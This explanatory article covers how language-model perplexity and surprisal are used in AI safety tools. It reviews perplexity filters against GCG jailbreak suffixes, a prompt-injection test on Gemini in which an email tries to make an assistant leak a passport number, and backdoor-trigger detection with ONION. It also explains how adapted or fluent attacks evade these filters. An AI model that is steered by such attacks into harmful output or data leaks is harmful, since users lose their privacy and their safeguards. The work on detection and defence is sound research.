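# Language-model likelihood as a measure of information in AI safety tools

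## From probability to bits: what a model's likelihood measures

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces that actually appear gives the probability of the whole text, called its likelihood under the model. Chatbots use these probabilities to write, but a model can also score text from any source. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of a text's likelihood converts it to bits, with less probable texts getting more bits.

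Developers of AI safety tools use this bit count to flag strange prompts, look for hidden messages in model output, cap how much data could leave a system inside ordinary-looking answers, score novelty, and estimate what a model's internal states encode. Each use depends on whether the bit count tracks some kind of information that matters for safety. The shared word "information" makes this connection seem more obvious than it is.

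### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Psycholinguists use the same quantity to predict how long people take to read a word.

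Take a text of four tokens to which a model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Probability of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/1,024 |

Probabilities multiply, so surprisals add. The whole text has a surprisal of 10 bits, or 2.5 bits per token. Perplexity is two raised to that average: 2 to the power 2.5, about 5.7. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe perplexity as the effective number of choices the model has at each token. Here the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone picking blindly among five or six options. (Many papers, theirs included, use natural logarithms and powers of *e*. The perplexity comes out the same.)

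Perplexity is based on the average bits per token, so it doesn't show how the bits are spread across tokens. A text with three fully predictable tokens and one token at 10 bits has the same perplexity as the text in the table, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to an engineer looking for something odd.

Averages per token also depend on how long the tokens are. Suppose the four-token text has 16 characters, and a second model cuts it into eight shorter tokens but gives the whole text the same probability. The total is still 10 bits, but the average falls from 2.5 to 1.25 bits per token and the perplexity from 5.7 to 2.4, even though both models predict the text equally well. Bits per character avoids this problem, since it is 0.625 for both models. Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* made a similar conversion. It estimated 11.82 bits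 per English word from word frequencies alone, then divided by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter.

In practice the choice of vocabulary changes the total as well. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) trained models of several sizes on Wikipedia text with different vocabularies and measured how well each compressed further Wikipedia text. Switching from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens improved the smallest model's compression from 22.9% of the original size to 19.3%, but worsened the largest model's from 6.4% to 9.0%. A perplexity figure therefore means little unless the vocabulary is stated, and comparing the perplexities of two models with different vocabularies is a mistake.

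Surprisal depends on both the text and the measuring model, which is the model whose probabilities produce the score. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small language models on 3,085 unfinished sentences for which people had supplied about 52,000 distinct completions. The final probabilities from two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated at 0.92, but the highest rank correlation between any model and the people was 0.45. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating different models' surprisals as interchangeable, mainly because the models arrive at their probabilities so differently, layer by layer. The correlations may matter more to anyone building a detector, because two models can nearly agree with each other and still be mediocre measures of what people find predictable.

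### Why surprisal is a code length

The negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text is approximately the length, in bits, of the shortest message needed to send that text to someone who has the same model.

A sender and a receiver can agree on the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for four possible messages. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split a stream of digits into messages without separators. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and raising 1/2 to the power of each length gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) presents the general rule, called the Kraft inequality, that this sum cannot exceed 1 for any code of this kind. When the sum is already 1, giving one message a shorter codeword requires longer codewords for others, just as giving one message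 more probability leaves less for the rest. Every efficient code therefore corresponds to a probability distribution, and every distribution to a code in which a message of probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits.

Codewords are a whole number of bits long, but a token's surprisal usually isn't. For example, a token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and no codeword is that short. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1.

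The encoder begins with the full interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as the model's probability for that token. It keeps the slice of the actual first token. Then it divides that slice in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second token, and so on. For the text in the table, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64, then 1/1,024. Finally the encoder sends a binary fraction that falls inside the last interval. A narrower interval needs more digits. Delétang and colleagues give the encoded length as the text's surprisal, rounded up to a whole number, plus one bit, so the 10-bit text takes 11 bits. This small overhead is added only once, whatever the text's length.

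To decode, the receiver runs an identical model, divides the interval in the same way, finds the slice that contains the number, writes down that slice's token and repeats. Decoding works only if the two models match exactly. Shannon had the idea in 1951 with a person in place of the model. He asked a volunteer to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and the volunteer got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon argued that a sheet recording only the corrections holds as much information as the passage, because a mathematically identical twin of the volunteer would make the same guesses and could fill in the rest.

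Modern language models predict text well enough to compress it heavily. Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common compression program gzip. The 8.3% excludes the model itself, which the receiver must already have.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and the cost of a wrong model

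So far the probabilities have come from a measuring model. We now assume that the source (the person, model or process that produced the text) has true probabilities of its own. The source's entropy is the average surprisal of its output under those true probabilities. A fair coin, for example, has an entropy of one bit per toss. No code for the source's output can use fewer bits on average than its entropy. Shannon (1948) built information theory around this quantity in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

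Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, or of what a person will type into a chatbot, so a tool has to use the probabilities from its measuring model. The average surprisal it finds is the cross-entropy, which weights each text's surprisal under the model by how often the source produces that text.

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and tails 0.1, but the coin is fair. The model assigns heads −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and tails −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. Each comes up half the time, so the average is 1.74 bits per toss. One of those bits comes from the coin's unpredictability. The other 0.74 is the excess from using the wrong model, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

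The split always works. Write P for the source's probabilities and Q for the model's. For any outcome x,

−log₂ Q(x) = −log₂ P(x) + log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

because the P(x) terms on the right cancel. Averaging both sides over outcomes from the source gives

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

or, for the coin, 1.74 = 1 + 0.74. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source's. Training a language model consists of lowering its cross-entropy on a large body of text. The entropy of that text does not move, so, as Pan and colleagues point out, training amounts to squeezing the KL term.

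Any model's cross-entropy on a source is therefore an upper bound on the source's entropy. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues built a model that predicted each word from the previous two, measured its cross-entropy on a balanced sample of English, and concluded that the entropy of printed English is at most 1.75 bits per character. Shannon's earlier experiments with human guessers had suggested a lower figure, roughly one bit per letter when the reader can see the previous hundred letters.

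The bound holds only on average over everything the source might produce, whereas safety tools mostly score one string at a time. If the fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, that sequence has a surprisal of 10 bits under the coin's true probabilities, like every other sequence of ten tosses. The mistaken 90/10 model gives it 1.5 bits, and would give ten tails 33.2 bits. Only the model's average over all 1,024 sequences, 17.4 bits, has to be above the entropy. A low score for a particular text may therefore mean that the text really is predictable, or only that the model is wrong in a way that happens to lower the score.

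Shannon proved that for a statistically steady source, almost every long output has a surprisal per symbol close to the entropy, provided surprisal is calculated from the source's own probabilities. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a typical sequence of 100 tosses has a surprisal of about 47 bits. The most probable sequence, 100 heads, has a surprisal of only 15 bits, but it turns up about once in 38,000 attempts. Text can therefore be suspicious because it is too predictable, as well as because it is not predictable enough.

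### Four things called information content

People who say that a text "contains a lot of information" may mean any of at least four things, and a likelihood score directly measures only one of them.

Surprisal measures how improbable a text is under a source. It treats the text as one selection from everything the source could have produced. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is an encyclopaedia. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought this approach suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams well enough. He doubted that it made sense for a novel, since it is unclear what the other possible novels are or how likely each one was.

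Kolmogorov's alternative measures the information in a single string without considering its source. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. Most of that program's length goes to writing the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. The digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print any number of them. A language model that cannot compute pi would need about 3.3 bits for each digit beyond those it has memorised. Most strings cannot be shortened much. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant.

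No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, but a compressor gives an upper bound, because a compressed file plus its decompressor is a program that prints the original. A language model with arithmetic coding is a compressor, so its surprisal also gives an upper bound once the bits needed to describe the model are added. The later discussion of probes of a model's internal states depends on that extra term. A high score doesn't show that the shortest description is long, because a better compressor might exist.

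**Usable information.** Intercepted messages in a strong cipher may determine the enemy's plans completely, in the sense that unlimited computation would recover them. To an analyst with a laptop and no key they are useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure around this difference. Let Y be the thing to predict, X the signal, and V a stated class of predictors, for instance every predictor of a certain size. Then

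Hᵥ(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y) that any predictor f in V achieves without seeing X

Hᵥ(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any predictor f in V achieves when it sees X

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

The last line is the usable information, or V-information, that X carries about Y. It is the number of bits by which X improves that class's best prediction.

Suppose Y is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely. Without the message, the best predictor in the class has an average log loss of 1 bit. Suppose the best predictor that reads the message in plain English gives 90% probability to one answer and is right nine times in ten. The loss falls to 0.47 bits, so the message carries 0.53 bits of usable information. If the message is encrypted and no predictor in the class can break the cipher, the loss returns to 1 bit and the usable information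 falls to zero. Decrypting the message restores the 0.53 bits of usable information.

In Shannon's theory, that last step should be impossible, because processing a signal can never increase the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues accept this conflict because their definition is meant to capture how computation can create usable information for any real reader. If V includes every possible predictor, their measure equals Shannon's. V must also include predictors that ignore the signal, so the average is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the definition for individual cases and notes that the value for a single item can still be negative. A negative value means the model would have predicted that item better without its input.

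The obvious drawback is that the result depends on which V somebody chooses. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a signal in French, which is worth nothing to readers who know only English. They don't use log-probabilities, because comparing them across language models is brittle and sensitive to style. Instead, they measure how much the signal improves a reader's performance at a task. This is probably closer to what a safety team wants to know, but it requires a task with known answers, which a likelihood score does not.

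A model's likelihood does not measure what a text means or how much it matters to a person. Shannon excluded meaning from his theory on the first page of his paper, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone company has to carry every message, whatever it means, but a safety team has to consider meaning. The word "not" in a set of instructions may add only a few bits and still reverse what the reader does.

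An answer can also be conveyed in fewer bits without much loss to the reader. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, found that asking a model to rewrite its answer succinctly, and then compressing the rewrite, took about half the bits of compressing the original. In another experiment, a small model asked a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt at a problem, and each reply carried one bit. A full answer from the stronger model would have taken more than 3,000 bits, at the roughly 17 bits per token needed to pick from a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model used the ten replies to solve 23% of the problems that it had failed and the stronger model could solve. It solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain on those problems came from a second round of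 thinking, and the stronger model's replies added little.

#### Random tokens and encrypted files

Random noise shows how these senses of information differ. Suppose a thousand tokens are drawn at random, with equal chances, from a vocabulary of 200,000. Under the process that produced it, each token has a surprisal of log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, so the whole string has about 17,600 bits. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than that will print the string. Measured by surprisal or by the length of the shortest program, it contains about as much information as a thousand tokens can. But its usable information is zero, because a reader learns nothing from it about anything else.

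A language model's score for such a string will usually be higher still, because the model is trained on language and the mismatch adds KL divergence to the entropy. The compression tests by Delétang and colleagues include random data, which no compressor should be able to shrink. Chinchilla 70B's output was 100.8% of the original size, while small models trained only on Wikipedia produced output roughly double the original size. About half of that doubled output comes from the models' poor fit to the data.

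A model without the key assigns a well-encrypted file about the same likelihood as a random string. Yet the file may hold a company's customer records, which anyone with the key can recover in full. A likelihood score cannot distinguish the valuable file from a worthless random string, because the difference depends on what a particular reader can do with the text, and the score does not take the reader into account.

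### From a score to a verdict

Most tools that judge a text by its likelihood work the same way. A measuring model assigns each token a probability, and the tool combines the corresponding surprisals into one score: the total, the average per token, the highest average in any short stretch, or the difference from the score that a second (reference) model gives the same text. The tool then compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict, such as "block this prompt" or "a machine wrote this essay".

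Whoever sets the threshold usually scores a collection of harmless texts and decides what share of them the tool may wrongly flag. This share, the false-positive rate, applies to later texts only as far as they resemble the collection. A filter that blocks everything above 8 bits per token (a perplexity of 256) would pass the four-token text from the table and block the thousand random tokens. It would also block a customer's long list of serial numbers and pass a dangerous request written in plain, predictable English.

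## Screening prompts and training data by perplexity

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, an attack that gets chatbots to answer requests they normally refuse. The attacker adds a string of about 20 tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of the request. A program then repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix, keeping swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. After a few hundred rounds, the suffix often works. It usually looks like gibberish, and one well-known example includes the words "similarlyNow write oppositeley".

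Such a suffix doesn't look like ordinary text, so a language model gives it a very low probability. A perplexity filter was therefore one of the first defences researchers tried.

### How the filter works

The defender first picks a measuring model. It can be the chatbot itself, which can compute these probabilities as it reads the prompt, or a smaller model that needs less compute. GPT-2, released in 2019, is a common choice. The filter then computes the prompt's average surprisal per token and flags the prompt if it exceeds a threshold, usually one that few or no harmless prompts exceed.

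Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold differently, at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. Their filter therefore passes every one of those requests by design. The chatbot's own training should already lead it to refuse them, so the filter only has to catch the gibberish that would defeat that training.

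They tested the filter on five small open-weight chatbots, using GCG suffixes that had not been adapted to get past a filter. The suffixes were optimised on Guanaco and Vicuna, and succeeded against them 96% and 79% of the time when no filter was used. The filter let through at most 1% of the prompts with a suffix on any of the five chatbots. A second version, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately, let none through.

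Jain and colleagues then ran both versions on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them on average and the windowed one 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on the measuring model; the windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco. Part of the problem is probably that the threshold came from AdvBench, whose prompts are mostly short, well-formed English commands. Other kinds of ordinary prompts can easily exceed a threshold set that way.

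### Averages, windows and single tokens

The whole-prompt average can miss a short suffix in a long request because the rest of the text dilutes it. For example, a 20-token suffix might average 16 bits per token while the ordinary text around it averages 4.

| Text scored | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token request plus suffix | 10 bits | 1,024 |
| 300-token request plus suffix | 4.75 bits | 27 |
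| 300-token request alone | 4 bits | 16 |
| Any 10 tokens inside the suffix | 16 bits | 65,536 |

With these figures, a filter with a threshold of 8 bits catches the suffix after the short request but misses it after the long one, or after any other request of more than 40 tokens. A windowed filter splits the prompt into stretches of, say, 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any stretch scores too high. At least one stretch lies wholly inside the suffix and scores 16 bits, however long the request is.

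Scoring by window can cause more false alarms, however. A harmless ten-token stretch that contains a surname and a postcode can score far above the average for its prompt, so the threshold for windows has to be higher. Long prompts also contain more windows, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless window has a 0.3% chance of exceeding the threshold, and windows behave independently, a prompt with 32 of them has a 9% chance of a false alarm. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the windowed filter raised more false alarms than the whole-prompt filter on three of the five models.

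Defenders can also reduce dilution by scoring only the text an attacker could have written. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of this on Google's Gemini models. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions meant to make an AI assistant send back the user's passport number. The filter scores only the email, not the rest of the conversation. Against Beam Search, an attack that produces gibberish, the filter worked best with 20-token windows. It caught 81% of the malicious emails without flagging any harmless ones, and 90.5% when it flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. It did poorly against Actor Critic, an attack that produces readable text.

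*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that labels each token as ordinary or adversarial instead of using fixed windows. The method picks the labels that give the lowest total score in bits. A token labelled ordinary adds its surprisal under the measuring model. A token labelled adversarial is treated as a random draw from the printable tokens in the vocabulary, so it always adds the same amount, which is 15 bits if there are 32,768 printable tokens. Choosing the lower-scoring label for each token separately would flag many rare names, so the method adds a penalty whenever the label changes from one token to the next. By default, this penalty is about 29 bits, and each adversarial label lowers the total by about 1.4 bits.

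Suppose a surname in the middle of a normal sentence has a surprisal of 22 bits. Labelling it adversarial reduces the total penalty by 7 bits and brings a further 1.4-bit bonus, but the label has to change twice, which adds 58 bits, so the method labels the surname as ordinary. For the 20-token suffix in the table, the adversarial label reduces the penalty by 1 bit per token and brings the same 1.4-bit bonus on each, or about 49 bits in all. The suffix runs to the end of the prompt, so the label changes only once, which adds 29 bits, and the method flags the suffix by a margin of 20 bits.

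Hu and colleagues tested this on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without, and the method classified all of them correctly. Even the smallest GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor, was good enough as the measuring model. In the main test, 89% of the tokens the method flagged belonged to a suffix, and it found 98% of the suffix tokens. But the prompts without suffixes were plain English requests from the same source as the attacked ones, so the test doesn't show how the method treats code or Turkish.

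### Adding prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts generated by GCG and a much broader collection of about 175,000 harmless prompts, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests for code. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

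Many of the harmless prompts with extremely high perplexity were very short. The first few tokens tend to have high surprisal because the model has little context to predict them from, and a three-word prompt has too few later tokens to bring the average down. (Hu and colleagues' method ignores the first token for this reason.) A GCG prompt can't be that short, since it contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

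The classifier scored 94.2% on F2, a measure that gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. A plain threshold at a perplexity of 1,000, close to the best possible threshold, scored 87.2%. Excluding ten prompts that still had a placeholder suffix of exclamation marks, the classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. The F2 scores imply only one or two false alarms among some 26,000 harmless test prompts. However, the classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which have about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

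The near-absence of false alarms is impressive, but it depends on the perplexity and length of the attack prompts tested. Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG at its default settings on requests from a single list, so their attack prompts fall within a narrow range of both. A prompt with the same suffix after a 300-token request would probably look like an ordinary prompt on these two measures, based on the arithmetic in the table.

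### False alarms at realistic rates

Alon and Kamfonas found that harmless prompts could have high perplexity if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English, especially if they were short. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation and specialist jargon to the list. The Gemini tests raised similar concerns about code, web addresses and mathematics, and doubts that one threshold could suit every topic.

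When attacks are rare, even a modest false-positive rate means that most flagged prompts are not attacks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of which are attacks carrying a machine-made suffix. A filter that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 8.9% of the other prompts would raise about 89,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 890 would be a real attack. With the best windowed results from the Gemini tests (about 90% of attacks caught, 0.5% of other prompts wrongly flagged), one flag in 57 would be a real attack.

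For half the flags to be real attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low requires testing tens of thousands of harmless prompts that resemble the service's real traffic. Zero false alarms on 300 harmless emails is still compatible with a true rate of 1%.

The average also obscures differences between users. A programmer who pastes in error logs all day might trigger the filter repeatedly, while someone chatting in standard English might never trigger it.

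Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed" and thought that refusing one in ten harmless requests would be untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead. One candidate is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, usually without reproducing the exact tokens that made the suffix work. If the filter flags a harmless prompt, the user then faces little more than a short delay and a slightly reworded question. This seems the most sensible use of the filter, since the score is used only to select prompts for further processing.

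### Prompt guards in 2026

Some prompt guards still include a perplexity check. As of June 2026, *Jailbreak Protection*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, described two such checks, which developers have to switch on. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* names GPT-2 Large as the model used to compute perplexity, and NVIDIA presents the checks as a fast, lightweight alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe.

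One check looks for gibberish at the beginning or end of a prompt and flags a perplexity above 1,845.65. The other divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, flags results above a threshold, which the sample configuration sets at 89.79. This second check therefore looks for long prompts with low perplexity. It may catch some of the long, fluent jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed. But a prompt with a perplexity of 20 would trigger it at about 1,800 characters, so it could also flag a well-written one-page letter that a customer pastes in.

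Most guards seem to rely on methods other than perplexity. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reviewed widely used open-source detectors of prompt injection and found that they use combinations of three techniques: hand-written text patterns, trained classifiers, and comparison with a store of known attacks. Munirathinam proposes a more elaborate perplexity check but had not built it by July 2026. Perplexity checks are one of several options in NVIDIA's toolkit, which also supports the company's trained classifier, *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*.

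Researchers continue to look for statistical signals that take little compute. *Broken-Token* (2025) needs only a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It flags prompts with unusually few characters per token. Tokenisers reserve single tokens for strings that are common in their training text, so a prompt written in a cipher breaks into many short pieces. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* instead scores the model's uncertainty over the first ten tokens of its reply.

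### Looking for planted words

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor. For instance, the attacker inserts the meaningless word "cf" into some film reviews and labels all of them positive. A model trained on these reviews classifies any review containing "cf", the backdoor's trigger, as positive but behaves normally on other reviews.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for triggers by deleting words. Their method computes the perplexity of a sentence with GPT-2, then removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity again. A word's suspicion score is

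suspicion = perplexity of the full sentence − perplexity without the word

Removing "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" makes the rest much more likely, so "cf" gets a high score. The method deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model.

Because the score subtracts perplexities instead of bits, a fixed threshold makes trigger words harder to catch in fluent sentences than in sentences that were already odd. If removing a word lowers the average surprisal from 10 bits to 9, the perplexity falls by 512. If the average falls from 6 bits to 5, the perplexity falls by only 32.

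Qi and colleagues mainly used ONION on the inputs to a model that already had a backdoor. Across five attacks on classifiers of film reviews, tweets and news, it cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on clean text fell by only about one point. In one attack on film reviews, ONION found 76% of the triggers, but only 56% of the words it removed from poisoned sentences were triggers. These mistakes did little harm because removing a word usually doesn't change a film review's tone. The same deletions could be serious in a contract or a computer program.

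The method can also clean training data. On the film reviews, this lowered the success rate of rare-word triggers against BERT, a language model used here as a classifier, from 100% to about 13%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", the success rate fell by only 3 percentage points. Qi and colleagues explain that ONION deletes only some of the sentence's words, and the rest then act as the trigger. Fluency probably matters too, because each word in a natural sentence helps predict the others, so deleting one often makes the rest less likely.

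### Training the measuring model on harmful text

Developers who collect training text from the web often train a small model on clean text such as Wikipedia, then discard web pages to which it gives a high perplexity. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) reversed this by training a small model on 23,702 web pages labelled as adult or harmful and treating a *low* perplexity as a sign of similar content. Their model uses counts of short word sequences, so it can score a gigabyte of text in under a minute.

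The method used a perplexity threshold of 13.51, chosen on a separate set of labelled pages. On test pages it reached an F1 score of 99%, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. F1 combines the share of harmful pages caught with the share of flags that are correct. The method then flagged 1.01% of a gigabyte of text from OSCAR, a large web collection, that had not been labelled for testing. Conventional classifiers had flagged an implausibly high 65% to 79% of such text, though some had F1 scores above 90% on their own test data.

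A harder test used a file with no pages in the training, validation or test data. The method found four of the file's 31 pages that OSCAR had already labeled harmful. It also flagged 1,225 pages without a harmful label. Jansen and colleagues count these as newly discovered harmful text, but the existing labels can't confirm that.

They suggest that the model had learned the kinds of harmful content in the first 900 files, which supplied all its training pages, and that later files contained other kinds. The thresholds point to a stronger version of this explanation, that many of the harmful test pages were probably close copies of training pages, which is common among spam sites. With 2,634 training pages the best threshold was a perplexity of 2,906, and with nine times as many it fell to 13.51. Models based on word counts rarely get close to a perplexity that low on English text they haven't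 seen. The 99% may therefore largely measure how well the model recognised text it had already seen.

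## Why fluent attacks pass perplexity filters

Perplexity filters catch attacks that look strange but do much worse against attacks in ordinary language. This is because a prompt is harmful for what it means or what it leads a model to do, and a likelihood threshold restricts only its form.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example, with GPT-2 as the measuring model:

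| Sentence | Perplexity | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 | 7.1 bits |
| This film is bad | 237 | 7.9 bits |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 | 10.0 bits |

Reversing the meaning adds 0.8 bits per token, while a typo that leaves the meaning intact adds 2.9. A perplexity threshold of 1,000, close to the best one for Alon and Kamfonas's GCG prompts, would block the sentence with the typo and pass the other two.

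### How many strings can pass

Even a strict filter leaves an attacker an enormous number of texts to choose from. A model's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1. If a filter passes only strings with probability at least 2^−b, at most 2^b strings can pass, since any more would push the total above 1.

A typical GCG suffix is 20 tokens long. If a filter allows an average of 5 bits per token, a string of that length can have at most 100 bits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 2^352 possible 20-token strings, and at most 2^100 of them can pass. That is less than one string in 10^75, but it can still be about 10^30 strings.

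That figure is an upper bound. There is also a lower bound, because the filter must let normal text through. Suppose that half the time, 20 tokens sampled from the model have a surprisal between 70 and 100 bits. Each of these strings has a probability of at most 2^−70, so there must be at least 2^69 of them, or about 590 billion billion. The attacker needs only one that works. If one in a billion billion worked, hundreds of attacks would pass the filter.

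The defender can't solve this by tightening the threshold. Lowering the ceiling to about a million strings would require a threshold of 1 bit per token, which would block almost everything people write.

Many fluent strings can pass a perplexity filter, but an attacker still has to find one that works. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no fast prompt filter can work, whatever it measures. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that no fast program can tell from a harmless one. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, because it has to be much faster than the model to be worth using. The proof relies on a cryptographic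 assumption, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in contrived ways. The theorem shows that no fast filter can be guaranteed to work for every model, but a filter could still do well on a particular chatbot.

### Tests with adapted and human-written attacks

Jain and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, by giving the program that searches for GCG suffixes a second goal of keeping perplexity low. With a modest weight on that goal, the attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but they were only about as effective as the same harmful requests with no suffix. The best variant succeeded 52% of the time on average and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, though these averages don't show how often the same prompt did both.

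The result surprised Jain and colleagues, because attackers of image classifiers usually meet two such goals easily. They left open whether better search programs could do the same for text. Several later programs, including AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, produce suffixes that read fairly naturally and still get harmful answers.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, used a deliberately trivial definition of harm in which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". This definition leaves no doubt about which answers are unsafe, so any failure must come from how the defence enforces it. They trained three small chatbots to avoid the word, then found GCG suffixes that made the chatbots use it. A perplexity filter stopped all of these attacks. The filter averaged over the whole prompt, so ordinary text could offset a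 strange passage, and they adapted the attacks to exploit this. Almost all the adapted inputs had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions. The defence's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on one chatbot, 7% on another and 24% on the third.

Kim and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that no classifier based on perplexity and length could have stopped the adapted attacks. A lower limit on perplexity might catch inputs that score below every natural question, though it would also flag a lot of fluent text. The adapted inputs also still contained the gibberish, so a windowed filter would probably have found many of them. But they are still right, more broadly, that an input filter tests for a proxy for harm, and that attackers can look for harmful inputs that pass the test.

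Human-written jailbreaks contain no gibberish for a window to find. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, gathered 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, many of them role-plays, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. They tested the prompts on six open-weight models and scored them with a perplexity filter that used 10-token windows and five different thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. Before looking at the results, they predicted that the filter would detect almost nothing. It never fired, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. (A separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered 803 records, none of which had a perplexity score above the threshold.)

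The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. However, nobody had adapted these prompts to the filter, and an attacker could have copied them from a forum. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the choice of model mattered far more than the filter.

### What the filter is still good for

Pratap and colleagues describe their result as a failure in how perplexity filters are deployed rather than how they are designed. That seems fair, since researchers built the filters to catch gibberish, and it is hard to find a better score than perplexity for that job.

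*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a text is a string of uniformly random tokens or a sample from the measuring model. The best test between two possible sources compares the text's probability under each. Under the uniform source, all texts of a given length are equally probable, so the comparison depends only on the text's probability under the measuring model, which determines its perplexity at that length.

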